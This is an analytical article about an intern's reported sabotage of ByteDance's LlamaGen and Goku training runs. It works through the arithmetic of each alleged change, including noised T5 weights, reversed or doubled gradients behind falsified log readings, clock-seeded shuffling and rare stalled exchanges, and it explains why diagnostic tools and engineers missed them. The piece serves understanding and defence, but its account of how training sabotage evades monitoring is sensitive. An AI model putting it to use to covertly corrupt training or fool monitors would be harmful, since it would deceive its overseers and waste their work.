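The published accounts give little support to the idea that an intern in advertising technology reached ByteDance's main AI models because the company had failed to isolate its teams from one another. Readers could easily get that impression from early commentary, which blamed lax security in general. People in the industry whom ChinaTalk consulted also agreed that a gifted intern could sabotage training alone at a company with weak controls.

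LlamaGen, Goku and VAR all belonged to the same team. Two of VAR's five authors and LlamaGen's first author also co-wrote the Goku paper. In its October statement, quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, ByteDance likewise placed the interference within the commercial technology team. The company denied that its large models were involved and said that Tian had never interned at its AI Lab, although his online profile suggested otherwise.

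ByteDance has an obvious interest in making the affair look small. But the colleagues have every reason to describe the full extent of the damage, yet they name only their own team's projects. According to the October post, nearly 30 people were harmed, about as many as one would expect in a single group and its helpers.

Some of those helpers came from other parts of the company, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the trouble also affected infrastructure staff from outside the research group. Yanghua Peng, for example, co-wrote both the Goku paper and the paper by Wan and colleagues. But the infrastructure engineers lost time because they were working on Goku, and nobody has publicly accused Tian of reaching Seed's own training runs.

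The colleagues describe weak separation between users, and between projects, inside one team. If access followed the project, that would explain Tian's rights on the machines that trained VAR, but not why he was on Goku's. Either the team gave everyone access to all its machines, or Tian got past a limit that applied to him. According to the December letter, he gained unauthorised access through the checkpoint back door, so there may have been some barrier around the machines. The shared folders had no barrier, by the colleagues' description.

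## What the reported changes did to training

Tian's former colleagues say he used this access to change training in half a dozen ways. Some would stop a run, which people notice within minutes or hours, while others would let it continue but make the model learn badly. No outsider has published a test of the altered code, but simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of what each change would do and whether it fits the problems the colleagues describe.

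### Noise in LlamaGen's text model

*Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (2024), the LlamaGen paper, describes a series of models that generate images from category labels and one 775-million-parameter model that generates them from written descriptions. Only the model that uses written descriptions needed T5, so a damaged T5 would not have affected the others.

The colleagues say Tian added random noise to T5's weights and then rescaled them so that their overall size, or norm, stayed the same. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For example, the two weights (3, 4) have a norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. Adding noise of (5, −10) gives (8, −6), which has a norm of 10. Halving both numbers gives (4, −3), which has a norm of 5 again.

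Suppose two weights determine how strongly T5 responds to a word. Each word has two numbers, such as (3, 4) for "dog" and (4, −3) for "teapot". The program multiplies each weight by the corresponding number and adds the results.

- Original weights: dog 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25, teapot 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0
- Altered weights: dog 4 × 3 + (−3) × 4 = 0, teapot 4 × 4 + (−3) × (−3) = 25

The altered weights respond to teapots and ignore dogs, yet anyone who measured only their size would find nothing wrong.

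How much meaning survives depends on the amount of noise. In a large model, random noise is almost perpendicular to the original weights, so the similarity between the old and new weights is about 1/√(1 + r²), where r is the size of the noise divided by the size of the weights. A similarity of 1 means the weights point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity is 0.995 when the noise is a tenth as large as the weights, 0.71 when it is equally large, and 0.32 when it is three times as large. *双面田柯宇* calls the noise strong, but the press accounts give no figure. T5 also passes text through 24 layers, so errors in one layer feed into the next.

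A file checksum would have exposed the change. A program calculates this short number from every byte of a file, so people can check whether their copy matches the publisher's. A toy version might add the first weight to twice the second, which gives 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 for the original weights and 4 + 2 × (−3) = −2 for the altered ones. Real checksums are much longer, and two different files almost never share one.

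A checksum helps only if there is a trusted original to compare with. Hugging Face has one for T5's weights, but not for text features that a team calculates itself. If Tian supplied LlamaGen with features from a damaged T5, a checksum could only have confirmed that nobody had changed them since.

The image generator could still have learned what pictures look like in general without understanding the descriptions, so its loss would probably have fallen for a while. It could also have memorised some of the wrong numbers, because a fixed set of altered weights gives the same output for "dog" every time. But similar descriptions would no longer reliably get similar numbers, so what the generator learned from one description would be of little use for the next.

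*双面田柯宇* reports a more dramatic failure, in which LlamaGen's pictures broke down into blocks of colour and noise from mid-March and their FID rose above 80. A damaged text model alone would more likely have produced decent pictures of the wrong thing. There may have been a second fault, or the article may be embellished.

It also says LlamaGen's first author spent weeks adjusting the optimizer and checking the storage. According to 快科技, the altered copy was in a shared directory, and training recovered after he downloaded T5 again. The LlamaGen paper was out by June 2024 and called its text-to-image model competitive. If the colleagues are right, the noise wasted weeks of the project's work but did not ruin its final result.

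### Updates in the wrong direction

The colleagues also describe an altered optimizer that moved a model towards higher error. *双面田柯宇* reports that this happened only occasionally and only on some processes, which makes the damage less obvious. If every process had done it at every step, the loss would have risen from the start and the team would have suspected the optimizer at once.

The one-weight model from earlier shows how. In the first step, process A correctly moves from 2 to 2.35, while process B has the altered optimizer and moves down to 1.65. Each process then calculates its next gradient with the weight it now holds, and they average the results as usual. This is what happens if B reverses every update:

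| Step | Weight in a healthy run | Average loss | A's weight | B's weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 6.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 4.4 | 2.35 | 1.65 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 2.61 | 3.2 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 2.5 | 3.22 | 0.78 | 11.4 |

Now suppose B reverses only the first update and works normally from then on. Both processes apply the same average at every later step, so the gap of 0.70 between their weights never closes. They exchange only gradients, and the ordinary routine never compares the two copies of the weight. A settles at 3.96 and B at 3.26, where their gradients cancel out. Training appears to have finished, but a healthy run would have settled at 3.4.

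On a large job, the average loss can easily hide a problem in one process. If one of 800 processes has twice the loss of the others, the average rises by about 0.1 percent. *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that engineers commonly assume synchronised updates keep all processes in agreement. It proposes comparing the processes' losses and gradients before averaging them.

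Copies of a model's weights have also diverged by accident. During the training of BLOOM, a large open language model, a bug applied gradient clipping to only one process in each group. Weights that should have been identical no longer matched, and no error message appeared.

In Goku's case the damage could have spread further than the example suggests. The 2025 paper by Ge and colleagues describes groups of GPUs, each of which splits a complete copy of the weights among its members. If Goku was already trained this way in mid-2024, with eight GPUs in a group, each GPU would have held one billion of the largest model's eight billion weights. A reversed update on one GPU would have directly damaged only those one billion. But the other seven GPUs in the group would have used the damaged weights to calculate their gradients, which go into the average that every group receives.

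Restarting from a checkpoint gives every group the same weights again, which removes the gap but not any damage already saved.

### Enlarged gradients

According to 虎嗅网, the colleagues found an altered clipping routine that doubled every gradient while the logs showed normal values. With a norm limit of 5, for example, clipping shrinks a gradient of (6, 8), whose norm is 10, to (3, 4), and doubling turns it back into (6, 8). The routine would also double small gradients that clipping would have left unchanged.

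With the simplest optimizer, this is the same as doubling the learning rate, and the effect depends on how high the rate already was. In the one-weight model, each step multiplies the distance from the best weight, 3.4, by 1 − 5 × learning rate. At a rate of 0.05 that factor is 0.75, and doubling the rate makes it 0.5, so the model learns faster. At a rate of 0.3 the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots 3.4 but gets closer with each step. Doubling that rate makes the factor −2, so the weight overshoots by more each time and moves further away.

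Doubling the gradient has almost no effect on the updates AdamW makes. The affected projects probably used AdamW, since one of the files that the colleagues say they found in Tian's directory had AdamW in its name. AdamW divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient is always 3, the result is 3/√9 = 1. If it is always 6, the result is 6/√36, which is also 1.

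虎嗅网 compares the change to a car with its accelerator pressed down, its brakes broken and its speedometer showing a steady speed. That comparison overstates the effect of a constant doubling under AdamW.

A change that comes and goes can do more harm, because AdamW's two averages react at different speeds. With PyTorch's default settings, the average gradient mostly reflects the last ten or so steps, and the average square the last thousand. Suppose the true gradient stays the same throughout:

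- If the doubling starts in the middle of a run and continues, updates are about 1.8 times their normal length after 20 steps. After 700 steps they are still about a quarter too long.
- If the doubling affects only one step, that update is just 10 percent too long.
- If one gradient becomes a hundred times too large, that update is 3.3 times its normal length. Within 50 steps the updates shrink to about a third of normal, and after 1,000 they are still less than half. The model lurches and then crawls.

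Each process keeps its own averages, so a constant doubling on one process would also cancel out. But an occasional doubling on a few processes would make their copies of the model drift away from the rest, much as an occasional reversal does.

Accidents support the view that oversized gradients can go unnoticed. *Plumbline* (2026), a study of how to check training programs, describes a fault affecting DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model from China. The program combined the same contributions twice, which gave a few of the model's weights eight times their proper gradient, but the loss kept falling.

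Removing clipping altogether is more dangerous. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes experiments that introduced calculation errors like those failing chips make. With clipping, the loss spiked repeatedly but training continued. Without it, a single bad gradient drove the optimizer's running average of squared gradients to infinity. Every later update was then zero, so the model stopped learning. Doubling gradients after clipping would have left most of this protection in place, because no gradient could exceed twice the limit. A constant doubling therefore seems unlikely to have caused most of Goku's loss spikes. Reversed updates, or much larger and less regular enlargements, would explain them better.

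*双面田柯宇* also reports a change that would have kept ruined models running. When a calculation goes badly wrong, it produces a value that is not a valid number. Such values spread quickly because any sum that contains one is also invalid, and the run normally fails within a few steps. The altered code reportedly replaced these values with zeros when a program loaded its weights. A sum of 2, an invalid value and 3 then comes to 5, and the run continues although part of the model no longer works. According to the article, damaged models trained for days in this condition.

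### A data order that never repeats

According to 字母榜, the altered shuffling routine that the colleagues found on 30 July took its seed from the clock, measured in nanoseconds, instead of giving all processes the same seed. No two processes read the clock at the same moment, so each shuffled the data differently.

In the earlier example with eight pictures, process A took pictures 5, 8, 7 and 6, and process B took the other four. If B shuffles independently, it might get the order 7, 3, 8, 5, 1, 2, 4, 6. It still takes every other picture starting with the second, so it gets 3, 5, 2 and 6. The model trains on pictures 5 and 6 twice and never on 1 or 4.

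With R processes, each one takes a random 1/R of the data. The chance that a particular process leaves out a given example is 1 − 1/R, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − 1/R) multiplied by itself R times. That comes to 25 percent for two processes, 34 percent for eight and 37 percent for 800. With hundreds of processes, one pass through the data looks like this:

| Times the model sees an example | Share of examples |
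|---|---|
| Never | 37% |
| Once | 37% |
| Twice | 18% |
| Three times | 6% |
| Four times or more | 2% |

*双面田柯宇* claims that the model trained on some data dozens of times while missing large amounts of other data. The model would have missed large amounts of data if every process had the altered code, but it is very unlikely to have trained on any example dozens of times within one pass. Goku's final collection had about 196 million images and clips, and the most repeated of these would probably turn up about eleven times. The chance that any example would appear 24 times is less than one in a quadrillion.

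Over dozens of passes through the data, the model would see most examples dozens of times even without the sabotage. Frequent crashes could also cause heavy repetition if each restart went back to the beginning of the same shuffled list. Seeding the shuffle from the clock would prevent that, because every restart would get a new order.

Losing 37 percent of the data in one pass is wasteful but seldom disastrous. The next pass makes up for much of it, and after three passes the model has missed only about 5 percent. The loss is even smaller if only one machine had the altered code. For example, if that machine runs 8 of 800 processes and only those 8 shuffle by the clock, the model misses about 1 percent of the data, nearly all of it from the shares those eight should have covered. The team reportedly found the altered copy on just one machine, so the effect on learning may have been tiny.

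The reported changes might also have mixed up clips in video training. Ge and colleagues describe splitting long clips across several GPUs, because a single clip can be too large for one. If each of those GPUs had shuffled the data differently, the model might have received the beginning of one clip joined to the middle of another. Whether this could happen depends on how Goku loaded its data in 2024, which no public account explains.

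The reported changes would certainly have made training unrepeatable, even if they altered only one process. Ge and colleagues write that Goku's checkpoints included the state of the random-number generators, but a process seeded from the clock would not use that saved state. An engineer who returned to step 5,000 to investigate a loss spike at step 5,700 would have fed the model different data than in the original run.

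### Processes that miss an exchange

The colleagues say another change occasionally made a process act as if it were outside its group during an exchange, which stalls the run. According to 虎嗅网, Tian's directory contained four files named 18, 19, 20 and 21, which stood for odds of 1 in 2^18 to 1 in 2^21.

The average time before a stall is

1 ÷ (probability of missing an exchange × exchanges per second)

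Nobody has published the rate of exchanges in Goku's runs, but the model's design allows a rough guess. The largest version has 40 layers. In each step, every layer needs about three exchanges to collect and update the divided weights and about four more to handle the sliced clips, which makes about 280 exchanges across all layers. If a step took a little over nine seconds, which is plausible for long video clips, there would be about 30 exchanges a second.

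| Odds of missing any one exchange | Average time to a stall |
|---|---|
| 1 in 262,144 (2^18) | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 524,288 (2^19) | 4.9 hours |
| 1 in 1,048,576 (2^20) | 9.7 hours |
| 1 in 2,097,152 (2^21) | 19.4 hours |

These times are close to what the colleagues report. They say Goku's training first broke down every day or two, and later could hardly run for two or three hours. Moving from the longest odds to the shortest makes stalls eight times as frequent, which would turn one a day into one every three hours. This supports their account only modestly, because a different guess about the exchange rate would change every figure in the table.

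The stalls would also have come at irregular intervals. With an average interval of 9.7 hours, about one in ten stalls would happen within the first hour, and one run in twelve would last more than a day without stalling.

If the reported odds are right, the change was probably active on only one process or a few at a time. The figures above are for one process with the altered code. If all eight processes on a machine had it, the average time to a stall would drop to between 18 minutes and 2.4 hours. If all 800 processes on a hundred machines had it, the average would be under a minute and a half even at the lowest reported odds, and nobody could have trained anything.

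Stalls like these waste a lot of GPU time, but a team can work around them. Suppose the processes wait ten minutes before giving up, a restart takes another ten, and the program saves a checkpoint every hour, so a stall loses half an hour of work on average. Each stall then wastes 50 minutes on every GPU, or about 670 GPU-hours on 800 GPUs. Even if a run stalled every 2.4 hours, about 70 percent of its time would produce work the team could keep. The stalls alone would have made Goku slow and exhausting to train. The colleagues say meaningful experiments became impossible only later, when loss spikes were frequent as well.

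### Stopped and frozen jobs

Tian, who admits only to stopping or freezing jobs, dismissed all talk of viruses and of "attack and defence" as groundless, 字母榜 reports.

Stopping a job does limited damage. The owner loses the work since the last checkpoint and the time until someone restarts the job. If the program saved a checkpoint every hour, five stops in ten days would destroy about two and a half hours of training, or 1 percent of the total. The delays before the restarts could easily waste more time than that.

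Freezing a job can waste much more time than stopping it, because a frozen job still appears to be running. If each of the five jobs froze in the evening and its owner noticed eight hours later, the intern would lose 40 hours of computing, a sixth of the ten days. Tian has not said how many of the five he stopped and how many he froze, so even his own account allows for a wide range of losses.

The colleagues also accuse Tian of stopping individual processes in large jobs. The October 2024 post that ChinaTalk translated had already said this left large experiments stuck. A stopped process has the same effect as one that misses an exchange.

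### Lost time and corrupted results

A training run that stops or stalls loses time, but its last checkpoint is undamaged. The hidden changes could also damage the checkpoints or lead researchers to draw wrong conclusions from their experiments.

| Reported change | Does a restart from the last checkpoint fix it? | What else it could spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped jobs and stalls | Yes, except for the lost steps | Schedules |
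| Reversed or enlarged updates | Only if the damage began after the save | Later checkpoints and any model built on them |
| Shuffling by the clock | No, but the weights may need little repair | Attempts to repeat a run or compare two |
| Noise in T5 | No, the run loads the same bad data again | Every experiment that used T5's output |

Research on failing chips suggests that it is hard to tell from the loss whether a checkpoint is sound. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that calculation errors can go unnoticed when engineers watch only the loss, although extreme errors ruin the model. Because some errors fade as training continues while others do lasting harm, *TrainSDC* (2026) measures both the largest change in the loss and the change that remains at the end. A team that found tampering after several months would have had to test or discard its old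 checkpoints. *双面田柯宇* reports that Goku's team repeatedly discarded checkpoints that had taken weeks to produce.

Small errors can also lead researchers to wrong decisions. Suppose a new design lowers the loss by 0.01, but hidden damage raises the loss in that run by 0.02. The team would reject the better design and might never test it again. Nobody outside ByteDance can tell how many such decisions the LlamaGen and Goku researchers made in those months.

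The tampering does not seem to have done lasting harm to the finished models. Goku ranked first on VBench, a standard test of video generators, in January 2025, according to Ge and colleagues. The press accounts mention no published result from either project that the tampering made wrong.

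## Why the tampering passed for ordinary failures

The colleagues say Goku's training began to fail in May 2024, but nobody suspected sabotage until 30 July. The engineers blamed the hardware, the data and their own code, which was reasonable because large training runs often break down even when nobody interferes.

### Where the time went

Tampering comes to light in three stages: somebody notices a symptom, somebody suspects that a person caused it, and somebody finds proof. The accounts vary widely in how much detail they give about how long each stage took.

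| Account | First act to visible symptom | Symptom to suspicion of a person | Suspicion to proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues, on LlamaGen | Two weeks at most | About four and a half months | Not stated |
| Colleagues, on Goku | Not stated, probably a day or two | Two to three months | One day |
| ByteDance | Not stated | Not stated, but the whole lag is at most two months | Not stated |
| Tian | Not stated, probably hours | Not stated | Not stated |

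The code that added noise to T5 dates from March, and according to *双面田柯宇*, LlamaGen's pictures started going wrong in the middle of that month. According to 字母榜, a fresh copy of T5 fixed the problem, but nobody established the cause at the time. The project's first author had a working model again and little reason to keep looking, so the team didn't find the explanation until it went back through its records after July.

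Goku's symptoms can't have taken long to appear either. At the odds reported for the altered exchanges, the first stall would have come within hours or about a day. From some point in May until 30 July, the team knew that its runs were failing but not why, and it had proof one day later.

ByteDance's dates, as TechNode relays them, cover the tampering but not the search for its cause, and Tian's ten days cover only his own actions. According to DoNews, he says that he lost access to the company's systems soon after he was caught, but not how anyone came to suspect him. In his version, the team already knew that one intern was stopping other people's jobs. If so, they should have suspected a person almost as soon as a job stopped, and it is harder to see why colleagues spent months testing machines. Either fewer people knew about the intern than Tian suggests, or Goku's failures looked nothing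 like a stopped job.

### How often a healthy run breaks down

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 language models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. Multiplying the GPUs by the hours and dividing by the interruptions gives

16,384 × 54 × 24 ÷ 419 ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours per interruption

At Llama 3's rate of interruptions, a run on 800 GPUs, the size the colleagues describe, would break down about every 2.6 days even without tampering. Meta attributed about 78 percent of Llama 3's interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

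Other training runs have had lower or much higher failure rates. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware trouble almost every week while training a language model on 480 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, and estimates one failure every 18 minutes for a job on 100,000. Older figures are worse per GPU. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites more than 40 interruptions in two weeks when Meta trained its earlier model OPT on 992 GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure, an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs.

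The last column below converts each rate to 800 GPUs, assuming eight GPUs per server and failures in proportion to the number of GPUs.

| Training run | Source | Reported rate | Same rate on 800 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | One every 4.3 days |
| K2, 480 GPUs | *LLM360 K2* | Almost every week | One every 4.2 days |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 419 in 54 days | One every 2.6 days |
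| Meta, estimate for 100,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues | One every 18 minutes | One every 1.6 days |
| OPT, 992 GPUs | *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* | More than 40 in two weeks | One every 10 hours |
| Meta, 1,024 GPUs | *TrainMover* | One every 7.9 hours | One every 10 hours |

The rates differ by a factor of ten, so a wide range could count as normal. Goku's engineers also had fewer figures than this table shows, because the Llama 3 paper did not come out until July 2024, the month in which the colleagues say they found the altered code. OPT's record was older and well known, and anyone who judged Goku by it in May would have expected a breakdown every ten hours.

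The colleagues say Goku's runs at first broke down every day or two. *双面田柯宇* has every two or three days, which would be almost exactly Llama 3's rate. If ordinary failures strike independently of one another, the chance of a bad week in a healthy run is easy to work out:

| Interruptions in one week | If the normal rate is one per 2.6 days | One per 1.6 days | One per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
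| Four or more (about one every two days) | 27% | 65% | Nearly certain |
| Seven or more (one a day) | 2% | 17% | Nearly certain |
| 56 or more (one every three hours) | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |

An interruption every other day is unremarkable at any of these rates. One a day is unusual at Llama 3's rate, but a healthy run would still have a week of daily interruptions about once a year.

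Many of the early breakdowns would also have been genuine. If Goku stopped every 1.5 days from all causes, and mach

ine faults and ordinary bugs caused one stop every 2.6 days, more than half of the stops had an innocent cause. Engineers investigating those would have found broken parts, which would have made hardware a more convincing explanation for the rest.

Later, the colleagues say, a run could hardly last two or three hours, which means eight to twelve stops a day. At Llama 3's rate, the chance of eight in one day is less than one in a hundred million, and even at the worst rate in the table it would happen about once a year. Weeks of this could not have passed for normal wear, and the team put people on watch around the clock. The team had noticed the symptom, so the later delay came from blaming the wrong cause.

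The number of failures doesn't show their cause, though. Ordinary failures often come in clusters, because a bad machine keeps breaking a job until it is removed, and a bug in new code keeps breaking it until it is fixed. Goku could easily have had both problems. The project was a few weeks old, its code was changing, it was receiving newly rented GPUs, and engineers from another division had just joined. Meta's system was more settled. Over the 54 days covered in the Llama 3 paper, failures required significant manual intervention only three times, and automated tools handled the rest.

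### What ByteDance's tools look for

ByteRobust, a language-model training platform described by Wan and colleagues, shows how ByteDance's specialists approach a failing run. There is no account of whether Goku used it in 2024, but it probably reflects how people at the company thought about failures.

Most failures are easy to diagnose because the program prints an error message. The platform detects the failure within about a minute, and finding the faulty machine takes two to fifteen minutes. More than a tenth of the incidents give no such clue. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 5,506 stalls, 442 slowdowns and 148 runs that produced invalid values. A stalled job can print nothing until it reaches a time limit of 30 or 60 minutes. Engineers needed over an hour and a half to diagnose one stall by hand, and several days of background testing to trace another to defective GPU cores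 in two machines.

For jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, the paper also sorts a month of incidents by root cause:

| Symptom | Infrastructure | User code |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | 21 | 5 |
| Illegal memory access | 21 | 41 |
| Invalid values | 3 | 1 |

All 92 incidents fall into one of those two columns. "User code" covers unintentional programming and configuration mistakes, and there is no third column for deliberate damage. An engineer with this experience would have suspected infrastructure first when training stalled, and would have been right four times in five.

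When a run fails without an obvious culprit, ByteRobust works through a fixed sequence:

1. It tests the GPUs and the network, and replaces any machine that fails.
2. If every machine passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the run.
3. If the run fails again, it returns to an earlier version of the team's code.
4. If that doesn't help either, it repeats the job on small groups of machines to find a bad one.

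The early steps would have missed the kind of tampering the colleagues describe. After a rare stall, every machine passes its tests, the restarted run works for hours, and the incident looks like a temporary fault. Wan and colleagues had good reason to include the restart step, because simple restarts resolved 23 percent of the failures in 19 of their largest jobs. Going back to older code would have left an altered library in place.

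Replacing the machine could have been the most misleading remedy, because the fault would have disappeared in a fresh container and anyone watching would have concluded that the old machine was defective.

Wan and colleagues deliberately chose to remove suspect machines quickly, even along with several healthy ones, because an exact diagnosis can leave thousands of GPUs idle. This makes economic sense for broken hardware, but when the cause is sabotage, it discards the evidence even as it limits the damage.

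Meta's tools are built on the same assumption. Salpekar and colleagues built a program that identifies the GPUs a stalled job is waiting for, and tested it by causing about 1,500 failures in jobs on hundreds of GPUs. It identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. A tool like that could have helped Goku's team find where a run had stopped, but an engineer would still have had to ask why that server kept dropping out.

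### Faults that vanished on a second look

According to *双面田柯宇*, the values on one machine in a hundred would suddenly shoot up, but that machine behaved normally when engineers took it out and tested it alone. Only this article reports the normal test results, but 快科技 also writes that the same code sometimes worked and sometimes failed.

Rare triggers would explain this. The earlier estimate for Goku was about 30 exchanges between processes per second, or 54,000 in half an hour. If a process skips one exchange in 262,144, the highest of the reported odds, a half-hour test at that pace would miss the tampering about four times in five. At the lowest odds, it would miss it 97 times in 100. The engineers may also have run tests that didn't use the altered code. The usual test programs for GPUs and networks don't load PyTorch, so a machine with an altered copy would pass them every time.

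Rare faults also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. 凤凰网科技 reports that even when training recovered after a change, the team could seldom be sure it had solved the problem. If a run breaks down every day and a half on average, for example, the team needs about four and a half days without a breakdown, three times the average interval, to be 95 percent sure that a fix has worked. In ten weeks it could test about fifteen fixes, one after another.

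Even a team that had removed the real cause would probably have seen the run fail again during the test. At Llama 3's rate, ordinary failures would still have stopped the run every 2.6 days on average, leaving only an 18 percent chance of getting through four and a half days without one. After another breakdown, the team might have concluded that it had not found the cause.

When failures are more frequent, it takes less time to tell whether a fix worked. At one failure every two and a half hours, seven or eight hours without one are enough. But the colleagues describe several faults at once. Suppose four equally frequent faults together cause eight stops a day. If the team removes one, training will still stop six times a day on average, and eight or more times on one day in four, so the team could easily miss the improvement.

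### Runs that would not repeat

Engineers often find an intermittent fault by repeating part of a run. A machine that gives two different results from the same weights and data is probably defective, but if every machine gives the same wrong result, the fault is more likely in the code or the data. ByteDance's engineers routinely used this check in 2025. After a change meant only to speed up training, they sometimes went back several steps to confirm that the new loss curve matched the old one exactly.

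Shuffling by the clock changes the data on each run, which invalidates this test. It also misleads engineers, because a healthy machine that produces a different result every time looks very much like one with failing hardware.

The final step in ByteRobust's sequence also depends on repetition. In an example from Wan and colleagues, the platform splits 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, into groups of consecutive numbers and repeats the job on each group. The fault appears in the group containing machines 12, 13, 14 and 15. The platform then regroups the machines by their remainder after division by six, and the fault appears in the group containing machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 was in both groups, so it must be the faulty one.

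This method is quick and clever, but it works only if the fault appears in both rounds. If a stall occurs every ten hours on average and each round lasts one hour, the chance of seeing one in both rounds is about one in a hundred.

Engineers would not necessarily have been suspicious if a run gave different results when repeated. Salpekar and colleagues had to switch off several speed optimisations to get identical results every time, which teams in a hurry seldom want to do. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, gives another reason: clusters accumulate different combinations of frameworks, drivers and libraries, so two runs of the same experiment may use slightly different software. An engineer who found such differences between two of Goku's machines could easily have blamed careless administration.

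### Readings from the altered software

The team's monitoring also relied on the loss and gradient norm that the training program itself reported, so someone who changed the program could change the readings too. The colleagues say the altered clipping routine enlarged the gradients while reporting normal values.

ByteRobust also reads the loss and gradient norm from the job itself. Its monitor flags a fivefold jump in either, or an invalid value. A doubled gradient would have stayed below the fivefold threshold even if the routine had reported it correctly. If the colleagues are right that another change turned invalid values into zeros when a program loaded its weights, the warning for invalid values could have disappeared too.

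The team could still see the damage as spikes in the loss, but the normal gradient norm made those spikes confusing. Oversized gradients are among the first things an engineer checks after a spike. An engineer who saw a normal norm in the log would have ruled them out and suspected bad data or faulty chips more strongly.

ByteRobust also monitors network traffic and GPU activity from outside the training program. Both drop when a job stalls, but they don't help detect a run that computes the wrong thing at full speed.

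### Chips that make silent mistakes

The strongest reason to blame hardware was that faulty chips sometimes cause the same problems the sabotage reportedly caused. A GPU can return a wrong result without any error message, a fault that engineers call silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* notes that such errors get past the error-correcting codes that protect a GPU's memory, and that intermittent ones may recur only at certain temperatures, workloads or power levels. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, which studied machines that had failed in real use, found that errors occurred unevenly during training and followed different patterns on different machines. Because the errors can be intermittent, a faulty machine could easily pass a retest.

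Salpekar and colleagues report that 37 of the interruptions in their 32,000-GPU job, about 5.5 percent, came from silent corruption or other numerical trouble. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. *双面田柯宇* says Goku's engineers saw something similar on their one bad machine.

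At Meta's rate, a healthy job on 800 GPUs should have numerical trouble of this kind about once in 80 days. At Llama 3's rate, where silent corruption caused 6 of the 419 interruptions, it would be about once in six months. Goku's loss spikes were far more frequent than that, so random chip faults can't have explained them.

One defective server could have explained the failures, at least for a while. Meta's seven bad servers caused about five interruptions each. If seven servers in about 4,000 are bad, a job on a hundred servers has roughly a one-in-six chance of including at least one, which is high enough that a sensible engineer would check. The explanation should have become less plausible each time the team replaced a suspect server and the same kind of failure recurred on another. The press accounts do not report how often that happened.

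Clean test results would not have settled the matter either. Wan and colleagues report that the Nvidia diagnostic tool they use for silent corruption finds only 70 percent of faulty machines. Suppose an engineer starts out 80 percent sure that a machine is bad, and the tool finds nothing. If the tool never raises a false alarm, the chance that the machine is bad after all is

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 55%

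After one test finds no fault, a hardware defect is still the more likely explanation. A second clean test would lower that probability to about 26 percent if it were independent of the first, but a repeat with the same tool may miss the same defect.

By 2024, faults in this kind of hardware were a credible explanation for training failures. *TrainSDC* notes that Google's Gemini team had estimated that silent corruption could affect its training every week or two, though on a much larger cluster. An engineer at ByteDance who blamed a bad chip could have cited published evidence, but would have had none for sabotage, which also meant accusing a colleague.

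### An open investigation

According to 字母榜, Tian's colleagues write that he belonged to the debugging chat group and attended the regular meetings about faults on the cluster. The team reported its findings and suspicions there each day. The colleagues repeat the claim from *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award* that he then changed his code accordingly.

It is easy to believe that he was present for the team's discussions, since he led a large project on the team and knew the training software well. ByteDance could check this from chat records and meeting invitations. It is much harder to establish whether he used what he heard. The press has published no example of a code change that followed a particular discussion, and Tian did not describe on the podcast what he was doing during those months. If the dates on the scripts in his directory are reliable, investigators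 could compare them with the team's daily notes.

If the claim is true, the usual way of finding a fault would have been unreliable. Engineers rule out one cause after another, assuming that the fault doesn't change while they look for it. According to *双面田柯宇*, people in the group discussed whether the network switches were losing data or a PyTorch calculation was imprecise, and what they would test the next day. Someone who knew the plan could stop tampering with the component due to be tested for a day, and the team would then wrongly rule it out.

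Even without any such adjustment, the open meetings would have made suspicion less likely. The colleagues write that they shared everything because they trusted one another, and someone who came every day to help look for the fault would have seemed to be on their side.

### The people who kept watch

During the worst month or two, according to 字母榜, teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the training program 24 hours a day, and met every morning and evening to hand over the work. Seattle is 15 hours behind Beijing in summer, so its team could cover the Chinese night, from about midnight to eight in the morning, during its own office hours. According to the October 2024 post, though, some colleagues worked through the night without making progress.

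Nobody has published how many hours the work took. If only one person watched at a time, watching around the clock for a month or two would take 90 to 180 eight-hour shifts. The real total must be higher, because most of the work was investigation. 凤凰网科技 describes people repeatedly reading logs, restarting jobs and trying to reproduce faults on different machines. They had to set up, run and interpret another experiment for each idea they ruled out.

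The colleagues also describe heavy psychological strain. 虎嗅网 reports that the repeated failures led many of them to doubt their own technical judgement. Researchers change something before nearly every run, so when a run fails, they naturally suspect their most recent change. That spring, LlamaGen's first author had likewise looked for the fault in his own optimizer settings.

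## How the altered code was found and traced to one person

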